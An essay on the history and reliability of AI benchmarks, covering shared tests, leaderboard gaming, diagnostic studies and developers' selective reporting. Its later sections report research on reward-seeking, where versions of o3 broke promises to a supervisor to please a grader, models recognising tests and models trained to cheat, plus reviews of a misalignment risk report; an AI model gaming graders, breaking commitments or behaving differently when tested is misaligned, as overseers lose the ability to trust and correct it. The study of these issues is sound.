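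IBM's work on speech is the best evidence that private research could produce important ideas. ARPA invited Jelinek's group to its meetings in the 1970s, but the group did not compete. It treated speech recognition as a problem in probability. Given a sound signal A, the system looked for the sequence of words W that made

P(A|W) × P(W)

as large as possible. The first term is the probability of hearing that signal if someone says those words, and the second is the probability that someone would say them at all. IBM estimated the second from counts of three-word sequences in text. By 1984 it was aiming to recognise a vocabulary of 5,000 words in close to real time, using sentences from IBM's own correspondence.

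The rest of the field later adopted much of this approach. IBM could measure errors on its own recordings, so it did not need a neutral body to confirm that the method worked. But even IBM, the strongest private group, needed more data than it could easily obtain, and it wanted a shared collection of data more than a shared contest. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA for a large American collection of text. He thought a university should hold it, because anyone with useful material would charge a company as rich as IBM too much. Wayne organised the effort, and the result was the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which still distributes data to researchers.

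Histories of this kind also favour successful tests. CASP and ImageNet are famous because researchers achieved remarkable results there. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei, who has built two popular benchmarks, names several tests that did less well. He admired BIG-Bench, a very large collection of tasks, but thinks few people used it because it was so awkward to run. He thinks the first version of HELM was a great effort but had too many measures. Nobody has made a fair estimate of what shared tests achieve, which would have to include all those that researchers ignored.

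### How a shared target narrows research

Church helped bring data and measurement into language research in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues only wanted "a seat at the table". He later concluded that they had been too successful and had left little room for other kinds of work. He and Hestness complain that the research literature has become a giant leaderboard, in which researchers must report a better number without having to explain why their method works.

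A leaderboard can also discourage a promising idea in its early stages. The speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan made this argument in their 1996 paper *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. The standard systems had been refined through years of small adjustments, so a new approach would usually do worse at first, and researchers who needed a good score at the next evaluation would abandon it. AlexNet partly answers this argument, since a shared contest helped an unfashionable method win acceptance. But its designers entered once the method was already far ahead, and the contest did nothing to support neural networks during the decades when they were behind.

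Some research stalls because the measure stops working. Church and Hestness give the example of programs that label each word in a sentence by part of speech, such as noun or verb. These programs agree with human judges about as often as the judges agree with each other, so the score cannot separate a reasonable difference of opinion from a mistake that no person would make. Better judgments would cost money, and the task has too little commercial value to justify paying for them.

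Commercial and scientific fashion also affects which tests people build. Wei describes benchmarks as incentives, and argues that one of a research leader's main duties is to decide which one the team should try to improve. His own benchmark of medical tissue images attracted only 40 citations and little interest outside that specialty. He also reports that researchers stopped measuring summarisation and translation because language models became good at these tasks faster than anyone could devise good tests. This helps explain why Reiter's imaginary buyer could find no benchmark for her task.

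DARPA and other sponsors noticed the same problem. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, observed that systems did much better in academic contests than on the tasks that government and industry cared about. Church and Hestness think that warning sponsors their results may vary is a poor excuse, and they want evaluations to cover the sponsors' problems.

### Shared tests and neutral scoring

People often describe all these episodes as victories for independent evaluation, but the arrangements were different.

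| Test | Were the answers secret? | Who scored? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech test, March 1987 | Only partly; both teams had the list of possible sentences | The teams, with further analysis by the Bureau | DARPA continued the series with more formal methods |
| TREC's annual contests | Yes | NIST | Most systems improved from 1992 to 1997 |
| Papers reusing TREC data, 1998–2008 | No | The papers' own authors | Many claimed improvements, no overall gain |
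| ImageNet contest | Yes | The organisers | Neural networks won over the field after 2012 |
| CASP | Yes | Independent assessors | Biologists quickly accepted AlphaFold 2's result |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | Mostly the developers | Scores rose from 33.2% to 80.8% in 18 months, then OpenAI retired it |

Shared data and a common measure seem to account for most of the speed of progress. Liberman's researchers tested themselves every hour, and no neutral body could have scored them that often. Companies put large efforts into SWE-bench even though they scored their own results. This evidence supports publishing good tests, but an outside examiner may add little to a team's daily progress.

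Neutral scoring did more than shared data to settle which claims were true. The search papers published from 1998 to 2008 had excellent shared data, but their authors chose their own comparisons, which created an appearance of progress. This evidence is not conclusive, because search methods may already have been close to the limit of what those collections could measure.

In 2015 ImageNet's organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit about 200 sets of answers over six months, although the rules allowed only two a week. By trying many versions and keeping the best, a team can raise its score without improving its system much. The organisers could see the submissions because they ran the scoring server, and they barred the team for a year. If Baidu had held the correct answers and scored itself, nobody outside the company would have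 known about the extra attempts.

Neutral scorers can also use material that no team has seen. Yvette Graham, writing for the OECD, describes machine translation contests in which the organisers collect new documents from the internet for each round. Many people then judge the translations without knowing which system produced them. This costs more than automatic scoring, but it gives teams less opportunity to prepare for the test or exploit a flaw in the scoring program.

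All these contests compared methods or models, so they provide little evidence about audits of products already in use. In such audits, an outsider looks for harm and tries to make a company fix it, as in the well-known studies of face recognition.

Computer hardware offers a closer parallel to the practitioner's problem. In the late 1980s, buyers had to choose among many incompatible machines, and each manufacturer published results for the applications that suited it. In 1988 John Mashey and others founded SPEC, which assembled a set of common applications. Manufacturers reported how much faster their machine ran each one than a standard machine, and combined these speed-ups in a geometric mean. With two applications, a machine that ran one four times as fast as the standard machine and the other at the same speed would score √(4 × 1) = 2.

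The manufacturers still reported the results, but they could no longer choose only the flattering applications. Church and Hestness explain that the average helped buyers decide which machines to examine more closely, and that manufacturers could also report each result separately for buyers who wanted more detail.

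## Whether outside studies explain why models succeed or fail

Church and Hestness complained that researchers could climb a leaderboard without explaining why their method worked. Buyers need explanations too. Suppose a model leaves the drug allergy out of some of a hospital's discharge summaries. If the model tends to miss facts near the end of long notes, the hospital can move allergies to the top, but that will not help if the model fails to recognise a Dutch abbreviation. The score could be the same in both cases. Supporters of independent evaluation argue that outsiders can find such causes through experiments called diagnostic studies.

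### How a diagnostic study works

To test a hypothesis about why a model fails, a researcher changes one feature of the task, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether performance changes as the hypothesis predicts.

To test the idea about long notes, the hospital could take the notes of 100 patients with one allergy each and prepare two versions of every note. One version mentions the allergy near the top and the other mentions it near the end, in the same words. Suppose the summaries come out like this:

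| | Included when at the end | Left out when at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included when at the top | 68 | 27 | 95 |
| Left out when at the top | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model included the allergies of 95 out of 100 patients when they were at the top of the note and 70 when they were at the end. Position made no difference for 71 patients. Of the other 29, 27 had their allergies included only when they were at the top, and 2 only when they were at the end. If position had no effect, those 29 should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 600,000 tries. An ordinary test with half the notes in each form would have given a score of about 82% without showing that position affected the result.

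Moving a sentence might also make a note harder to follow. The hospital can check whether this matters by moving an unimportant sentence to the end instead. If the model still includes about 95 allergies, the disruption is not causing the omissions. The hospital would still not know what inside the model makes it overlook facts near the end of a note, but it would know enough to rearrange its notes.

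Marking answers right or wrong can miss smaller effects. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of misleading cues in physics problems, describes a finer measure. The researchers write several versions of each problem, with different cues but the same correct answer, and calculate

S = the largest value of [log p(original) − log p(changed version)]

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. S is zero for a model that ignores the cues. The researchers count a problem as sensitive if S reaches 0.5, as it would if the probability fell from 80% to about 49%. The model might still answer correctly at 49%, so ordinary marking would show no change. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model whose probabilities anyone can read.

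### A shortcut in judging what sentences imply

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "the judge was paid by the actor" implies "the actor paid the judge". A program can get this right by ignoring word order and assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. But it would then wrongly judge that "the actor was paid by the judge" also implies "the actor paid the judge".

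The researchers had reason to expect this shortcut because in MNLI, the standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers made every sentence plausible so that a program could not succeed just by rejecting absurd statements.

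The study tested four models, including BERT, which was then among the best and scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were nearly perfect on the half of the examples where the shortcut worked. On the other half, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Ordinary people scored 75% on one half and 77% on the other, so the half where the shortcut failed was not simply harder.

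The cause could have been the models' design or their training data. To find out, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model with 30,000 extra examples of the same kinds as those in HANS, but not taken from it. This added about 8% to the training set, and the models then generally did very well, but one that ignores word order still failed where word order mattered.

The repair was limited, because BERT scored 0% on one kind of passive sentence when the researchers left it out of the extra training. BERT is also much smaller than current models, so its scores don't show how those models would perform. But few later studies have traced a failure from a suspected cause to a working remedy. These researchers could do so because they had both the models and the training data.

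### How likely the answer is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this training should affect how the model performs other tasks. A model should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task.

One of the eleven tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same whether the message is sensible or nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of messages that were unlikely strings of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

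They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears online more than 100 times as often as one that shifts each letter by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that had not been exactly planned when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

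A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tests. It did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with the same letter. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

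The researchers' explanation had therefore predicted the behaviour of a model that did not yet exist, which is good evidence for it. But McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether the effect arose while o1 was writing text or choosing between lines of reasoning. OpenAI showed users the length of the reasoning but not its content.

In April 2026, programmer Al Sweigart tested several newer models on a Caesar cipher and concluded in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that even the fast ones could read it. He used a shift of 13 and a sensible message, so his check does not show whether models still do worse with rarer shifts or unlikely messages. A model could avoid the problem by writing and running a short decoding program, as McCoy and colleagues suggested in 2024.

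### Facts that models learn in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They made up facts about fictional people and their achievements, such as "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", so that no model could have already seen them in training. They then trained GPT-3 on these facts through OpenAI's service.

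After training on sentences that put the description first, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. In that second case, when given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so even its probabilities showed no sign that it had learned the reverse direction.

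The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each fact had appeared in GPT-4's training data, or in which order. OpenAI might also have trained the model to avoid revealing personal information, but the researchers found the same imbalance in Llama-1 models without such training, which makes this explanation less likely.

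The failure to reverse a statement concerns facts a model has to remember from training. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the failure is unlikely to cause much trouble for a hospital that supplies the whole patient record with each request.

Other researchers soon worked on remedies. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the problem to the training objective. GLM, which has a different objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%, and a new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta, which develops Llama, describes training models on text both forwards and backwards while keeping chosen parts, such as names, in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks,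 so a developer's researchers had used an outside finding to produce a remedy. Leading developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether released models use this method.

### Leaked questions or weak reasoning

GSM8k is a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it. The scores alone could not show whether the models could do school maths or had been trained on the questions.

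Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

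Some models, including Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Scores tended to fall more for models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old test, which suggests they had partly memorised it. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorising was probably not the only cause.

The best models scored about the same on GSM8k and on the new problems. Their developers may have kept GSM8k out of the training data, or the models may be able to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half the new problems.

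In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, keeping the steps needed to solve it the same. Google's Gemma2-9B still scored over 12% higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered the 25 models' scores more than changing the names did. GPT-4o, however, scored almost as well as it had on the original questions.

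Mirzadeh and colleagues added to math problems a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, a question about the price of 12 pens might also mention that three were slightly shorter than the rest. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. The researchers suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead copy steps from their training data.

The experiment found a real weakness in the models of 2024, but it could not show whether the cause was a general failure to reason or something narrower. School maths problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model could learn to use every number it finds and still do the rest of the reasoning properly. Such a model would also fail when the researchers added a clause with a useless number.

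### A dispute over whether the test or the model failed

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared models that reason at length with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles of gradually increasing size. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the largest. The team saw this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limit.

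*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply published the same month, argues that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required answers longer than the models could output. Its human author credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but readers can check the arguments regardless of who wrote them.

One of the puzzles involves moving a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, N disks need at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, though the method is the same. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect answer is 0.999¹⁰²³, or 36%, for ten disks and practically zero for fifteen, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse in reasoning.

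A model that can't reliably carry out a long procedure has a weakness, even if it can produce the correct method. A limit on output length also can't explain failures on solvable puzzles with short answers. The *Comment* recommends checking that every puzzle has a solution and accepting answers in other forms. If a model fails to list 32,767 moves but writes a correct program that produces them, the problem was writing out the long list rather than finding the method.

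### What goes wrong in current models

The claim that language models cannot reason is now harder to defend. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and they wanted to know why the same models still fail at things most people find easy.

Google researchers built Humanity's First Exam by collecting mistakes that people had posted on X and Reddit, then writing new questions that each tested a single skill, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four versions correctly in every run for 85.8% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best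 with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Small changes to a question still cause leading models to make mistakes, though much less often than in GSM-Symbolic.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, but that figure depends partly on how many of the questions contained pictures. The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence of the cause. More reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text, as one would expect if the models were misreading the picture and then reasoning from the wrong facts.

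*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models according to their apparent cause. It attributes 53% to misreading what is visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it faces, and 41% to failing to infer what the picture implies but does not show. Only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Reiter is most interested in these shared failures. But the categories are judgments about individual mistakes, and an experiment that changed one feature of each picture would be more convincing.

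Better overall scores can hide a persistent fault. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of difficult visual questions, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as models improved overall. A warehouse operator who wants to count boxes from photographs should therefore test counting separately.

Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the same information either in one message or spread over several, and the models did 39% worse when it was spread out. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss was still 33% when the researchers repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. Users can act on this without knowing how the model works internally, by gathering the facts into one message before asking for an answer.

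*Humanity's First Exam* complicates the case for outside evaluation because a developer carried it out. Google's researchers tested their own company's models alongside competitors' and published the weaknesses they found. They used only the models' answers, so a well-funded university could have done the same study. But they also relied on outsiders. Ordinary users supplied many of the first clues, and Google launched the benchmark with a public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for finding more failures, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

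### An explanation that needed the developer's help

Some causes of a model's success or failure are not visible in the finished model. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

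The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. They did this rather than describe the grader's preferences in the prompt because capable models may recognise such a description as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one example. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

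The study compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's behaviour had come to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

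These versions had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which may have lowered the rate of broken promises in both groups. This matters less for the difference between the groups, because both received similar material.

Only OpenAI had the saved versions, and no outsider could have learned from the finished o3 how the tendency grew during training. Apollo took part as OpenAI's partner, which makes this second-party work. Outsiders can still apply the method to open-weight models. Højmark and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and found an average shift towards the grader's preference of 33 points in the original model and 86 in versions that others had trained to cheat on tests.

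These studies offer no proven fix for reward-seeking models. McCoy and colleagues corrected BERT by adding training examples in which its shortcut gave the wrong answer. But a reward-seeking model may give the rewarded answer on any new example, so there would be no error for training to correct.

### From explanation to repair

Outsiders can learn which features of a request change a model's answers just by observing its behaviour. That is often enough for a practitioner, who can reorder notes, combine messages or avoid relying on the model to count. With a closed product, outsiders still face the credit assignment problem, because a failure may come from the software around the model. Practitioners have similar trouble finding the causes of failures in products they build themselves.

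Researchers usually have to retrain a model to find out what in its training caused a fault, as they did for HANS and the reversal curse. They can do this with open-weight models and some closed ones. Berglund and colleagues retrained GPT-3 through a service OpenAI sold to the public, though they could not inspect the model's original training data.

The clearest repairs were made in experiments, and outside studies are much harder to credit with improving a commercial model. OpenAI's o1 had less trouble with rare tasks than GPT-4 did, but OpenAI had trained it to reason better in general and would have wanted to do so even without *Embers of Autoregression*.

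## How far developers' own results can be trusted

Practitioners usually first learn what a new model can do from the scores its developer publishes on release day. Critics rarely accuse developers of inventing these scores. They object that an accurate score can still mislead a buyer. A developer can bring this about in several ways, with or without meaning to:

- testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result
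- changing the tools or the number of tries between one model and the next, so that part of an apparent improvement comes from the test
- leaving out some of a benchmark's tasks
- comparing its own model at full strength with a rival's in a weaker set-up
- publishing nothing on subjects where the model may do badly

### How choosing the best attempt raises a score

Suppose a developer has N variants of a model, all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each test result differs from μ by a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the best of the N results will on average be

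μ + c_N × σ

where c_N is the average size of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 10 points, the gains are:

| Variants tested | c_N | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A developer that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score can expect that score to be 20 points too high, without giving its customers a better model. Using four times as much test data halves σ and therefore halves the gain from choosing the highest score. If some variants are better than others, choosing the highest score also tends to pick a better model, so part of the gain is real.

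### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of the contests between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unnamed variants on the Arena at once, and that the Arena published a score only for the version each developer released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 10 variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4.

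To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% margins, the standard error of each score is about 10 points and two identical copies should differ by about 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is consistent with chance. The researchers then entered two different candidates for a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

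LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It correctly notes that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the better of two results benefits from chance alone. LMArena's better argument is that this advantage fades as visitors cast new votes on the released model. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, half the figure in the table above.

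They also objected to a simulation in which Singh and colleagues estimated much larger gains, because its result depends on how widely the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The objection is sound, since the paper itself gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

The two sides also disagree about favouritism. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It says any developer may test as many of these models as the site can handle, and that Cohere had tested nine. Cohere employs the study's lead researchers and competes with the companies they criticised.

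If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. This should remove most of what a developer gains by chance. It would not reveal the rejected variants' scores, which Willison considers more important because they would show how reliably a company builds good models.

Developers also gain data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure how much a developer would gain on the Arena itself. It does show that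 a model can improve at the kind of request Arena visitors make without improving much at other tasks.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Meta announced in April 2025 that "an experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena (quoted by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz). That put it second. It fell to fifth when the Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

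The open-weight model Meta released was a different version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry "to optimize for human preference". They then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

Chance cannot explain a drop of 30 places. The first score was accurate, but a company that chose Maverick because of it would have downloaded a weaker model than the one tested. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving to start his own company, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reports the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

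### Two scores for o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics on which other models then scored about 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested o3 when it came out in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

OpenAI had disclosed the reason for most of the difference. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's research chief said at the announcement that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model use much more computing on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark and probably different software, so extra computing may not account for the whole gap.

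Customers needed the lower score, but most people heard only the higher one.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see all the solutions except those to a set of 50. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. The only promise not to train on the problems was verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

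None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The 50 problems with withheld solutions offer a partial check, because a model that had memorised answers should do much worse on them than on the rest. With so few problems, only a large difference would be convincing. The contract did leave Epoch free to test any model and publish the result, and Epoch published a score that embarrassed its funder.

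### The changing test behind SWE-bench scores

Developers reported scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as if they all came from the same test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* (2026), an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the benchmark's faults, describes how much the test varied:

| Model | Tasks used | Runs averaged | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
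| Claude 4 | 500 | – | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Reasoning at maximum effort |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submission tool |

Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 makes a score steadier but does not raise it on average, whereas dropping tasks can raise it. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If it would have failed all 23 of the tasks that OpenAI left out, its score on the other 477 is 83.9%. If it would have solved all 23, its score is 79.0%. The real figure is probably between these, but rival models' scores often differ by only a few points, so even a small increase could change their ranking.

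Tools and surrounding software can have a larger effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major upgrade to the group's testing software in February 2026. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), many models' scores then jumped although the models had not changed.

The number of tries per question affects a model's expected score when the tester combines the answers into one, instead of averaging the scores. On AIME, a school mathematics competition, OpenAI once reported a score for o1 based on the model's most common answer in 64 tries, then cut this to 8 tries for o3. Suppose two models each have a 60% chance of answering each question on a yes-or-no test correctly. A developer that tests its rival's model once per question, but takes the majority answer from nine tries of its own model, can expect to report 60% for the rival and 73% for itself.

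According to the essay, haste is more to blame than dishonesty. A team might plan ten runs, find just before launch that three have failed, and report five because everyone else is ready to release the model.

### What developers leave out

Buyers can question a developer's score only if the developer publishes one. Reuel and colleagues graded the detail in developers' reports on seven social topics from 0 to 3, and found that developers had become less forthcoming on some of them. The average grade for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier figure covers only four models, but the researchers also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

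Developers report most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. One said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay". Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

Outside evaluators provide much of the information missing from developers' reports on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance between groups, but they can only estimate energy use unless a developer discloses how much computing it used and where. When a developer's report omits a result, readers can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the outcome.

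### When the conclusion is stronger than the evidence

Developers also publish judgments about safety, which rest on many tests and a long chain of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It concludes that the risk is low, arguing among other things that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely.

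The testing group METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

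This disagreement is serious, even though both sides reached the same conclusion, because confidence based on a model's limits weakens as models become more capable, while confidence based on good safeguards might not. METR's reviewers had also seen Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a careful public reader would have formed too favourable a view.

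The review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues examined only Anthropic's report, without running tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, in November, which covered the risk that models might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

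### Why an outsider's score can be too low

Developers know better than anyone else which prompts and tools their models saw in training, and they can run the models for longer than outsiders can. A low score from an outsider may therefore reflect a poor test. Epoch's upgrade of its coding software suggests that its earlier scores understated what many models could do. When its result for o3-mini on FrontierMath differed from the 32% OpenAI had reported, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computing power. In a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, it added that it lacked "full insight into their methods".

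Under-testing matters most for safety, where an outsider wants to know the most a model could do. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR had too few hard enough tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

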